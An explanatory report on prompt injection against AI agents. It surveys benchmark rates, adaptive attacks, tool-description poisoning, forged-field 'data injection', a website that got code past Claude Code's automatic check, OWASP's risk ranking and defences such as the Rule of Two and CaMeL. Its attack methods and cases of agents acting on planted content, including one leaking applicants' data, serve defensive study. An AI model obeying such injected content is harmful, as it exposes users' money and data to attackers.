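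PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

The same results can support both views. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 998 of every 1,000 single attempts against Opus 5 fail, which would be an excellent result for a spam filter. But the success rate rises to 2.0% within 15 attempts, so an attacker who tries 50 such scenarios up to 15 times each should expect about one to work. That takes at most 750 attempts, which is few for someone who can automate them.

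In the largest public competition so far, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or 3.4%. Zou reports a 100% attack success rate in Gray Swan's competitions, but he also reports one violation in every 25 chats, so the 100% must mean that participants broke every agent at least once. The success rate per attempt is more useful to a user concerned about a single hostile email, while the share of agents broken at least once is more useful to a developer facing a determined attacker.

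### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a stored list of attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, includes such a list, and for some time researchers treated low attack success rates on lists like it as evidence that a defence worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable that evidence was by attacking 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, each with a method suited to it. Most of these defences had shown near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests.

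Their automated methods all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works, keeps the promising ones and revises them. In one version a language model suggests the revisions, and in another it is also retrained on the scores. A third uses the target model's internal values to calculate which words to change. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 participants revised attacks themselves.

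Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, are designed to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

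The 95% is not comparable with a success rate for a single attempt, because the search had a large computing budget and could keep revising its attacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded how much work an attack would take, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail. They also tested defences from 2025 and earlier, so the percentages don't apply to Opus 5.5 or Astra. Their study remains relevant because it shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results for the same defence.

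A case from August 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Auto Mode, where an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested this mode by running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a website that contained no harmful instruction but led the agent to run his code during an ordinary task. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that this worked in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but even a few successes show that the firm's 720 runs missed a type of attack.

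Gray Swan's replayed attacks fall between a fixed test and an adaptive one, because people devised them by trial and error but against earlier models. Dziemian and colleagues report that after their competition, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models for robustness research. A better score on a later replay may therefore partly reflect exposure to the same or similar attacks. Gray Swan plans to run new competitions every quarter, partly because stored attacks go out of date.

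Adding attacks to a fixed test does not help much if they are all alike. Chang and colleagues classified the cases in nine benchmarks by features such as whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack is split across several documents, and whether it waits for some condition before taking effect. Of all possible pairs of features, 13% appeared in none of the benchmarks. When the researchers gave 40 AgentDojo cases different features, some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original cases.

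Tests built around office work have produced much higher rates than those in the system cards. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach*, which uses long tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% rate for that model contradicts the claim, unless PromptArmor made it before Gray Swan's result came out. Both benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in AI security, and each company wrote its own scenarios. The results are good evidence that leading models still fail at some realistic tasks, but they don't show how common those tasks are.

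### The program around the model

A model's vulnerability also depends on the program that runs it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven programs that developers use to work with AI. All seven support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use the tool. In a tool poisoning attack, someone who controls a description hides an instruction in it.

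The researchers planted such instructions and intercepted the tool calls that followed. They found strong protections in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, but the popular code editor Cursor was highly susceptible. For example, attackers could get Cursor to use tools without authorisation and exploit inputs that it hid from the user.

Huang and colleagues also rated each program's risk based on its design and earlier reports of flaws. A program counts as high-risk if an agent can act on untrusted text without anyone's approval, and as low-risk if it keeps trusted and untrusted text apart and asks before acting. They rated Cline high, Cursor and Continue medium to high, Gemini CLI medium, and Claude Desktop and Claude Code low to medium. Langflow ranged from low to high.

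These ratings are judgements, not success rates, and a change of settings can make them outdated. Claude Code got its rating partly because developers saw each command before it ran. Auto Mode became the default in mid-August 2026, so that safeguard no longer applies to everyone. Even when a program asks for approval, the protection may be weak. Huang and colleagues note that Cursor's users get tired of clicking and approve commands in batches.

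### False facts instead of orders

Most tests of prompt injection check whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction. In July 2026, researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft described "agent data injection", an attack that doesn't need such an instruction. According to The Hacker News, the attacker falsifies information the agent relies on, such as who wrote a message or what an earlier check found. The agent then continues the user's task using the false information.

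In one demonstration, a planted product review made browser agents click "Buy Now" instead of "Read More", the correct button. In another, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer. If the user told a coding assistant to apply the maintainer's fix, the assistant would run the stranger's command, provided the user approved what looked like a routine step.

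The attack exploits the punctuation that applications use to separate trusted items, such as a sender's name, from untrusted content, such as the body of a message, in the data they give the model. Ordinary software reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a language model infers where one item ends and the next begins, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as a separate, trusted item.

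Data injection worked on all six models in the study, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It succeeded 31–43% of the time on structured data and between a third and all of the time on web pages. Several defences designed for agents blocked nearly every attack that used a hidden instruction, but data injection still succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. An accurate near-zero success rate on an ordinary prompt injection test can therefore leave out an attack with much the same consequences.

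The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models older than Astra and Opus 5, so attacks could succeed less often against the newer models. The attacker also has to know the format in which the application packs its data. This is easy to find for open-source programs and harder for cloud services, although Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that his team had extracted it from GPT, Claude and Gemini with jailbreaks. No one has publicly reported a real attack of this kind.

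Some defences help. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the attack on buttons because it labels each button with a random code that an attacker can't guess. Adding random tags to the names of data fields cut the success rate from about 49% to 29%. A stricter defence, which tracks where every piece of data came from, stopped the attack completely, but agents using it finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

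## Why does the experts' ranking differ from the incident record?

A success rate from a test doesn't show how often anyone attacks real systems. Public databases of software flaws and AI failures may provide evidence of this. In August 2026, OWASP compared thousands of entries from such databases with the judgement of security practitioners. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models, but it ranked twelfth in the databases.

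### How OWASP built the 2026 list

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Practitioners ranked the risks in the first two editions by judgement alone. OWASP (2026) describes the third as the work of "hundreds of AI security experts" and says its research is grounded in thousands of real incidents.

The project collected 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to read them. The classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to categorize, which excluded the other 1,075 (14%).

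Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as a project lead alongside Wilson, lists the four sources in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). The CVE register, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV (a database for open-source software) record software flaws, while AIAAIC collects incidents and controversies involving AI.

A flaw can enter the first three databases without anyone having exploited it, so some of the 7,714 "incidents" may not be attacks. A separate public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, also explicitly counts disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations as incidents. The number of entries doesn't measure damage either. EchoLeak has one CVE number, regardless of how many companies were using Microsoft 365 Copilot while the flaw was open.

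OWASP gave the practitioners' votes 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* quotes the project leads as explaining that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. The incidents still moved misinformation up from ninth place to seventh. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third with support from both the votes and the incidents.

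It is less clear how prompt injection stayed first. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the votes and the record fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which presumably came second in both. A weighted average of positions would then give that risk a 2 and prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, so prompt injection would lose first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions. If it combined scores, prompt injection could stay first as long as its lead in the votes was more than a third of its deficit in the record. Invicti's explanation is that OWASP thinks the record understates this particular risk, but ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final position.

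### How many people voted?

Invicti refers to the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, while Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29. They are probably counting different groups. OWASP's September announcement (2026) mentions "contributions from hundreds of AI security experts", which could include writing and reviewing as well as voting. Help Net Security mentions hundreds of voters only for the earlier editions.

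Lambros helped lead the project and gives the more specific figure, so 29 is the better estimate of how many people answered the survey he compared with the incidents. It is less certain that the same 29 people cast the votes that carried 75% of the weight, because ReversingLabs reports that, according to the project leads, hundreds of people gave input on this edition too.

Twenty-nine votes are too few to reliably separate a risk in sixth place from one in eighth. If half of the 29 voters put a risk among their top three, and they were a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. With 300 people, the range would be 44% to 56%. Prompt injection's first place is probably reliable, since practitioners also put it first in the two earlier editions.

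The voters are unlikely to be a random sample. People who volunteer for a project on AI security have probably spent a lot of time on prompt injection, and several of the project's sponsors and contributors quoted in OWASP's announcement are companies that sell protection for AI systems.

### What a kappa of 0.20 means

Lambros reports that the agreement between the survey and the record, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.20. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two sources would reach by luck:

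κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the sources always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. For example, suppose that a panel of experts and a database each sort 15 risks into three equal groups: high, medium and low. Two random sortings would put any given risk in the same group a third of the time, so they would agree on about 5 of the 15. If the experts and the database actually agree on 7, then:

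κ = (7/15 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.20

Chance accounts for 5 of the agreements, which leaves room for 10 more, and the experts and the database reached 2 of those 10.

The reported value has a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. In the invented case, that would range from agreeing on about 3 of the 15 risks to agreeing on about 11. Lambros acknowledges that the true agreement could be no better than chance or moderate.

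The interval is wide despite the 6,639 incidents, probably because the practitioners judged categories of risk rather than individual incidents, so kappa compares only as many items as there were categories. For the 15 risks in the invented case, a standard approximation gives an interval nearly as wide, from −0.12 to 0.52. Thousands more incidents would make the order of the record more reliable but would do little to narrow the interval.

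Kappa is also a single figure for the whole list, so it doesn't show which risks the experts' ranking and the record differ on, which is right, or why they differ. Lambros writes that the number "is telling you about our categories, not about our experts". He may be right about the categories, but kappa can't show that, because biased experts could produce the same low value.

### Three explanations and how to test them

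OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successes reach public databases. Lambros emphasises that the categories don't match, since most of the databases exist to record flaws in products. Another possible reason is that few serious attackers have tried yet.

Researchers could test these explanations in three ways. They could compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones, or reclassify recorded incidents by cause. They could also set up decoys, which are fake assistants with fake data left open to attack, and log every attempt.

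| Explanation | Poorly defended systems | Incidents recoded by cause | Undefended decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence effect | Many more compromises than in well-defended systems | Prompt injection stays low | Many attacks, many of them successful |
| Category mismatch | More compromises in companies' logs than in databases | Prompt injection rises sharply | No clear prediction |
| Few serious attackers | Few compromises here too | Prompt injection stays low | Few attacks, mostly crude |

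The explanations are compatible, and each could account for part of the gap.

### The defence effect

OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible up to a point, since safeguards as effective as those on Anthropic's browser agent should prevent some incidents.

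However, many systems lack such defences. If attackers were active and only good defences stopped them, companies running agents on weakly protected open models should be reporting compromises regularly. Published accounts of attacks in the wild do not show this. Some victims would stay silent or never notice an attack, but in that case under-reporting, rather than defence, would explain the low count.

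People at OWASP have also been pessimistic about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. If models are falling behind attackers, their own resistance is unlikely to explain the low number of recorded incidents. Controls outside the model, such as limits on an agent's tools, could still explain it.

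Sensitive information disclosure is a further problem for OWASP's explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet that risk ranks high in both the expert votes and the incident record. If effort were enough to keep a risk out of the incident databases, leaks should be rare there too. OWASP would need to explain why work against prompt injection succeeds so much better, especially since it considers prompt injection unsolved.

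The claim that defences keep incident counts low is also hard to refute without comparing well-defended and poorly defended systems. A high count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP interprets a low count as a result of hard work. Invicti goes further, saying that low counts "mean the defenses are working", but a shortage of attackers would produce the same counts.

If the effect is real, the risk with defences in place may be small even though the risk without them would be large. A security team deciding whether to keep paying for its defences needs to know the risk without them, while someone deciding whether to let a well-protected assistant read their email needs to know the risk that remains.

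### A mismatch of categories

Lambros concludes that the CVE system undercounts prompt injection because its designers built it to record specific flaws in specific versions of products. A prompt injection often has no version number and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken.

The most direct evidence for this comes from Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention language models or related software. They excluded 35 that concerned unrelated packages and randomly sampled 100 of the rest. Two researchers read each advisory, worked out how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and assigned the advisory to one or more categories in OWASP's 2025 list.

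Prompt injection applied to 18 of the 100 advisories, which put it third behind supply chain problems (44), such as a compromised component, and excessive agency (20). Two other categories applied to 17 each, so its exact rank means little, but it was clearly among the common causes.

The overlaps between categories suggest how prompt injection could go uncounted. Of the 18 advisories, 13 also involved excessive agency or unsafe handling of the model's output. In one, an attacker's text influences what the model passes to a tool, the program fails to check it, and the tool runs it as a command. The standard fields in GitHub's database can describe the last step as command injection, a much older type of flaw, but they can't record that a language model was involved. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label, they would have had to choose between prompt injection and its consequence.

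Shifat and colleagues also measured kappa, and got 0.76 for agreement between the two annotators before they discussed their differences. The annotators labelled the same advisories under the same written guidelines, so this figure is not directly comparable with OWASP's 0.20. But it suggests that people can apply OWASP's categories consistently when they are given a specific incident. Any mismatch probably comes more from which events reach the databases, and how the databases describe them, than from vague definitions.

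The study can't show how far prompt injection would rise in OWASP's own data. It covers only open-source packages, so it leaves out hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also sorts advisories into ten categories, while the twelfth-place ranking implies that OWASP considered at least twelve. A better test would be to recode OWASP's 6,639 incidents by cause, allowing several labels per incident.

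Another OWASP publication gives prompt injection a much larger role. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a June report in which OWASP links the technique to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. According to the article, prompt injection is the common element in most of the report's incidents. Two months later, OWASP ranked it twelfth in a different set of incidents. The two results are compatible if prompt injection is often one step in an attack that is recorded under another category. However, linking the technique to six categories is a judgement about what it can do, not a count of incidents. The article's opening example, a backdoored software package that users downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours, is at least as much a supply chain attack as a case of prompt injection.

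A mismatch has limits as an explanation, because the flaw databases do accept prompt injections when a vendor has something to fix. Besides EchoLeak, the CVE register includes an attack on GitHub Copilot, listed in Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, in which an attacker gets the model to edit a configuration file and can then run code. AIAAIC, OWASP's fourth source, collects AI incidents of all kinds, not only flaws that a vendor can patch. If the mismatch were the whole explanation, prompt injection should rank much higher there than in the three flaw databases. OWASP could check this by ranking each database separately, using data it already has.

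Specialists also change their minds about what counts as prompt injection. On 27 August 2026, Willison (2026) filed Rehberger's attack on Claude Code under prompt injection. Three days later he agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

### Attacks that nobody records

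Some prompt injections may not reach any incident database because nobody notices them. Lambros explains that monitoring software usually looks for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output. A model that follows an attacker's instruction produces none of these. It completes a task fluently, so the software reports that the system is healthy.

This would lower the count even if attackers were active, defences were weak and the databases had a perfect category for the attack. It also makes well-defended and poorly defended systems harder to compare, because a company with weak defences is likely to have weak monitoring too and could report few incidents for that reason alone. Researchers would therefore need to examine the agents' logs rather than rely on companies' reports.

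New legal duties may not help much. A European reporting requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

### Few serious attackers so far

If few capable people have tried prompt injection for profit, even unprotected systems will mostly have escaped harm. The searches of public web pages fit this explanation because they found no confirmed victim, but they did not cover private email or company documents.

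Decoys could fill part of that gap. Researchers could give an undefended assistant access to a fake mailbox, spread the address widely, and log every message that contains an instruction for the assistant. Because the assistant has no defences and the researchers keep their own records, neither the defence effect nor the way public databases classify attacks could lower the count. Frequent successful attacks would be strong evidence that the low public count is misleading. If few attacks arrived, that would be good evidence that mass attacks are rare, but it would reveal less about targeted ones, because a criminal who picks wealthy victims has no reason to write to an unknown address.

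The votes and the incident record need not conflict. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the votes reflect what practitioners worry about and the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Practitioners who expect attackers to start exploiting prompt injection soon could reasonably rank it first while agreeing that it has done little damage so far. Their votes would then be partly a forecast, which past incidents could neither confirm nor refute.

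The mismatch of categories currently has the best direct support, because prompt injection became prominent when Shifat and colleagues labelled advisories by how an attacker could exploit them. However, they counted flaws, and there can be many flaws even if there are few attackers. The defence effect has the least support, because it depends on a comparison that OWASP assumes in its explanation but does not provide.

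The choice between explanations may matter less to a developer than it seems. Lambros recommends spending money first on risks where the expert votes and the incident record agree, and limiting what a model can reach when it is wrong. Excessive agency is one of those risks, and it was also involved in 10 of the 18 prompt injection advisories in the GitHub sample. Cutting an agent's permissions therefore reduces the damage from many injections, whether prompt injection should rank first or twelfth.

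### Misinformation, the opposite case

OWASP uses "misinformation" for false or misleading output that seems credible enough for a person or a program to act on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it ranks near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap between the two rankings.

OWASP attributes the difference to voters underestimating the risk. A model's output used to appear only in a chat window, where a wrong answer could mislead only the person reading it. Now that output also triggers tools and generates code, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reports a serious but nonexistent flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

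But the gap could also come from how incidents are recorded. Misinformation needs no attacker, and the person who receives a false answer can often check it and complain. Prompt injection attackers want to stay hidden, so their attacks may be reported less often. A minor error and a major theft also each count as one incident, whereas a voter may rank a rare but damaging attack above a frequent nuisance.

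The choice of databases probably also matters. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 GitHub advisories, although they caution that this may reflect reporting practices. If the other flaw databases are similar, most of OWASP's misinformation cases must have come from AIAAIC. Misinformation's high rank would then depend partly on how many AIAAIC entries the project happened to include. Ranking the risks separately within each database would also test this.

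OWASP largely sides with the voters on prompt injection, arguing that the incident record understates the risk. On misinformation, it largely sides with the record, arguing that the votes are too low. Both judgements could be correct, but each one raises the estimate of a risk. OWASP has not suggested that voters overrate prompt injection or that the databases overrepresent misinformation.

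## On which points do experts disagree about severity?

Even specialists who have read the same tests and reports disagree about how serious prompt injection is. Some think the flaw is inherent in language models and nobody can remove it. Others call it overrated because they think the harm comes from applications that let a model do too much. Some expect attackers to fool the model sometimes, and say designers should limit the damage that follows. The companies that develop the leading models mostly argue that training and monitoring can make the remaining risk acceptable.

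A hypothetical example makes these arguments easier to compare. A user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for under $300 and book it. The agent searches the web, reads several pages and pays with the user's saved card, which has a $10,000 limit. One page contains hidden text claiming that every booking requires a separate $90 "verification deposit", payable to a specified account.

### A flaw in the architecture

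David C has noticed that many security professionals who know web applications well assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, and he thinks the comparison is dangerous. In SQL injection and in buffer overflows, an old type of attack on a program's memory, the computer handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose. He sees training and markers as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

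A team that thinks of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection may apply a fix and stop worrying. David C wants the people responsible for a system to accept that some risk will remain whatever they buy, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. On this view, the hotel agent's designers should plan for whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the payment tool. If the tool can pay anyone, they should plan for $10,000 rather than $90.

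David C also uses SQL injection as a warning. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave if developers embed language models in most applications without planning for injection. The precedent shows that serious harm can follow a quiet early period. It is only one precedent, though, and that wave ended because developers had a reliable fix to adopt. If David C is right that prompt injection has no such fix, a wave of attacks could last longer.

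The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, he argues that vendors can block particular attacks once they are discovered, but that general safeguards are impossible with today's models because the supply of new attacks is endless. He adds that developers train models for the average case, while security depends on the extreme ones. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Schneier and Barath Raghavan claim that every proposed defence gives attackers something new to exploit. For example, if developers mark untrusted text with special characters, attackers include those characters, and a second model added to check the first becomes another target.

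Schneier calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but he is less certain elsewhere in the same article. He writes that researchers don't know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. He also doesn't know whether someone could build a model that is immune to prompt injection but still receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

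Even a proof that the flaw is permanent would not establish how severe it is. People will always be open to deception too, yet restaurants still employ them as managers. Schneier describes a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The architectural argument is a good reason for the hotel agent's designers never to assume that the success rate is zero, but they can't use it to work out whether the rate is one in ten or one in ten million.

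### Overrated, or misnamed

The blogger chasepd accepts that a model that rejects 99.9% of injections will still fail once in a thousand attempts, but calls prompt injection "very overrated". A language model can only produce text, so an attack does harm only if an application acts on that text. For example, a customer might persuade a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for $1. The chatbot then sends the dealership's server an order at that price, and the server accepts it. The blogger asks why the server would accept that price from anyone. If it does, a customer could send the same order without the chatbot, so the flaw is in the server.

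According to chasepd, two other examples also show a traditional security flaw "masquerading" as a prompt injection problem. A chatbot that reveals another customer's records should never have had permission to read them. A restaurant's ordering system that accepts an order for 18 million glasses of water should have had a limit on quantities.

Joseph Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, asks people who report flaws to describe the actual bug, for example "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering", instead of labeling it a "prompt injection vulnerability". A developer can tell from that description what to change. Security registers similarly distinguish a weakness, a general type of flaw, from a vulnerability, an exploitable case of that flaw in a particular product. In those terms, Thacker's advice treats prompt injection as closer to a weakness.

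In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to Thacker, Miessler compares companies that accept the risk to a pope who goes among crowds because his mission requires it but is still exposed to attack. Miessler worries that if defenders dismiss injection as background noise, they will stop trying to reduce it. Much of this exchange is about the word "vulnerability", and it matters mainly because the word influences whether the model's developer or the application's developer has to fix something.

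An incident at Meta in mid-2026 supports chasepd's view. People took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. Willison thinks this hardly qualifies as prompt injection, because the attackers needed no trick. Meta had let the bot complete account recoveries by itself. An ordinary check that the person asking owned the account would have prevented the takeovers.

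The argument works less well for the hotel agent. When the agent pays the $90 deposit, the payment system can confirm that the card belongs to the user and that the user authorised the agent to spend money. The scammer couldn't have called the payment tool without the agent, so removing the model would also remove the attack. By chasepd's test, this is a real injection problem rather than an access-control flaw.

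The blogger chasepd, who calls prompt injection overrated, largely concedes this. The blogger writes that injection matters when an application gives the model a lot of capability and the model acts out of the user's sight, as with AI browsers or a coding assistant connected to the user's private code. The blogger advises readers to avoid AI browsers altogether, at least until their makers fix the worst bugs, and is therefore more cautious about browser agents than OpenAI, which sells one.

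Cai GoGwilt, co-founder of the software company Ironclad, which uses AI in its products, calls much of the fear "overblown" in a guest article for VentureBeat. He defines prompt injection as deliberate misuse by users, which puts the risk mainly on the company that provides the AI. That definition leaves out indirect injection, in which the user is the victim, so his argument barely applies to the hotel agent. He too concedes that nobody can prevent prompt injection completely, and recommends giving the model only the data and tools it needs.

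### Bounding the damage

If the harm depends on what an application lets a model do, designers can limit it even when an injection succeeds. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bars an unsupervised agent from combining untrustworthy input, sensitive access and the power to act or communicate externally in one session. Meta's three examples each restrict a different one of these properties. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse attacks.

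| Agent | What it can do freely | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private information | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses that it has made up |
| Research assistant | Read the web and send requests to any site | The browser has no saved logins and little private information |
| Internal coding agent | Reach and change production systems | The agent reads only material that has passed a filter based on who wrote it |

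The travel assistant is almost the same as the hotel agent. Under Meta's rule, it would show the user the $90 deposit and wait for approval. The protection then depends on the user, and Meta lists approving without checking as one way a design that follows the rule can still fail.

Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, which gives some evidence of how often people confirm blindly. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A traveller who sees a single payment request may look more carefully than a programmer who sees dozens of commands. But a scammer would make the deposit look routine, whereas the command in the study was obviously dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because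 it was replacing human approval with its own automatic check.

OWASP's Ariel Fogel, who works for the AI security company Pillar Security, told Poireault that the Rule of Two and Willison's lethal trifecta are "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences, since attacks have worked with only two of the properties present. He also warned that familiar controls can fail. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it included every command the attack needed. Fogel still favours limiting what an injected agent can do over relying on prevention alone, as does the OWASP project lead Rock Lambros.

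CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, aims for a stronger guarantee than human approval can give. It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the web. It writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
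3. When the program needs something from an untrusted page, a second model reads the page. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks those labels against security rules before it calls a tool.

For the hotel agent, the program might collect prices, pick the cheapest hotel under $300 and make one payment. The demand for a $90 deposit reaches only the second model, which can't add a payment to the program. CaMeL would therefore block this attack even if the wording fooled the second model.

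But the attacker could instead give a false price or account number for the hotel. The program would then make the planned payment to the wrong person. A rule that allows payments only to businesses in a trusted directory could prevent this, but it would also exclude small hotels that aren't listed. If a user asks for the best deal anywhere on the web, the content of web pages determines who gets paid, even when the models are separated.

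CaMeL also makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested it on systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. When every agent ran under CaMeL, the share of professional tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so the researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns.

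On a separate benchmark, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had rates of 36.1% and 24.6% without it. Fable 5's unprotected rate was already 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's was zero. For the strongest models, the measured gain in security was small compared with the loss in usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks the benchmark used, and that adaptive attackers could do better. A designer who trusts the measured rate will consider the 13.4-point loss in usefulness large, while one who expects better attacks may accept it in return for the guarantee.

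The guarantee also failed between agents. In one test, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database passed safely through two agents as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers pass untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, which stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. One of the researchers works for AI Sequrity, so the team has some commercial interest.

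*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects, more fundamentally, that nobody has mathematically proved that CaMeL enforces what it is meant to. CaMeL's creators call work on such a proof a "crucial direction". Systems that track information this way often allow exceptions to their rules to stay usable, and a reviewer needs to check those exceptions.

### Training and monitoring

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people have learned to live with although nobody has eliminated them. Its December 2025 post about the Atlas browser describes a cycle for keeping ahead of attackers. The attacking model behind the resignation email tests each injection in a simulator, then uses the agent's response and step-by-step reasoning to revise it. OpenAI retrains the agent against the attacks that work and strengthens the other safeguards. If it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can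 add that technique to the same cycle.

Some protection depends on the user. Fortune (2025) reported that when Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to a "logged out mode", in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to give narrow instructions.

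The strongest argument for this approach is that most attackers want a profit. If the $90 deposit scam fools one hotel agent in 10,000, a vendor that notices several payments to the same unfamiliar account can block the account and retrain the model for everyone. The first victims lose money, but the scam may become unprofitable before it spreads. This approach should help much less against an attack written for one finance director, which may never be repeated.

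Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts described the risks as "a feature not a bug". Willison objects to using one AI system to guard another because the guard is also unpredictable. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the human testers, but it would have missed the other 11%. When Johann Rehberger later got malicious code past the check, Claude sometimes detected it and tried to stop the program, but in a few runs the check blocked Claude's attempt.

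Willison thinks developers have made attacks much harder by training their models, and that an automatic check is better than asking people to approve every action. He prefers a sandbox, an enclosed environment with fixed rules that limit which files and network connections an agent can use. He would still not use an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

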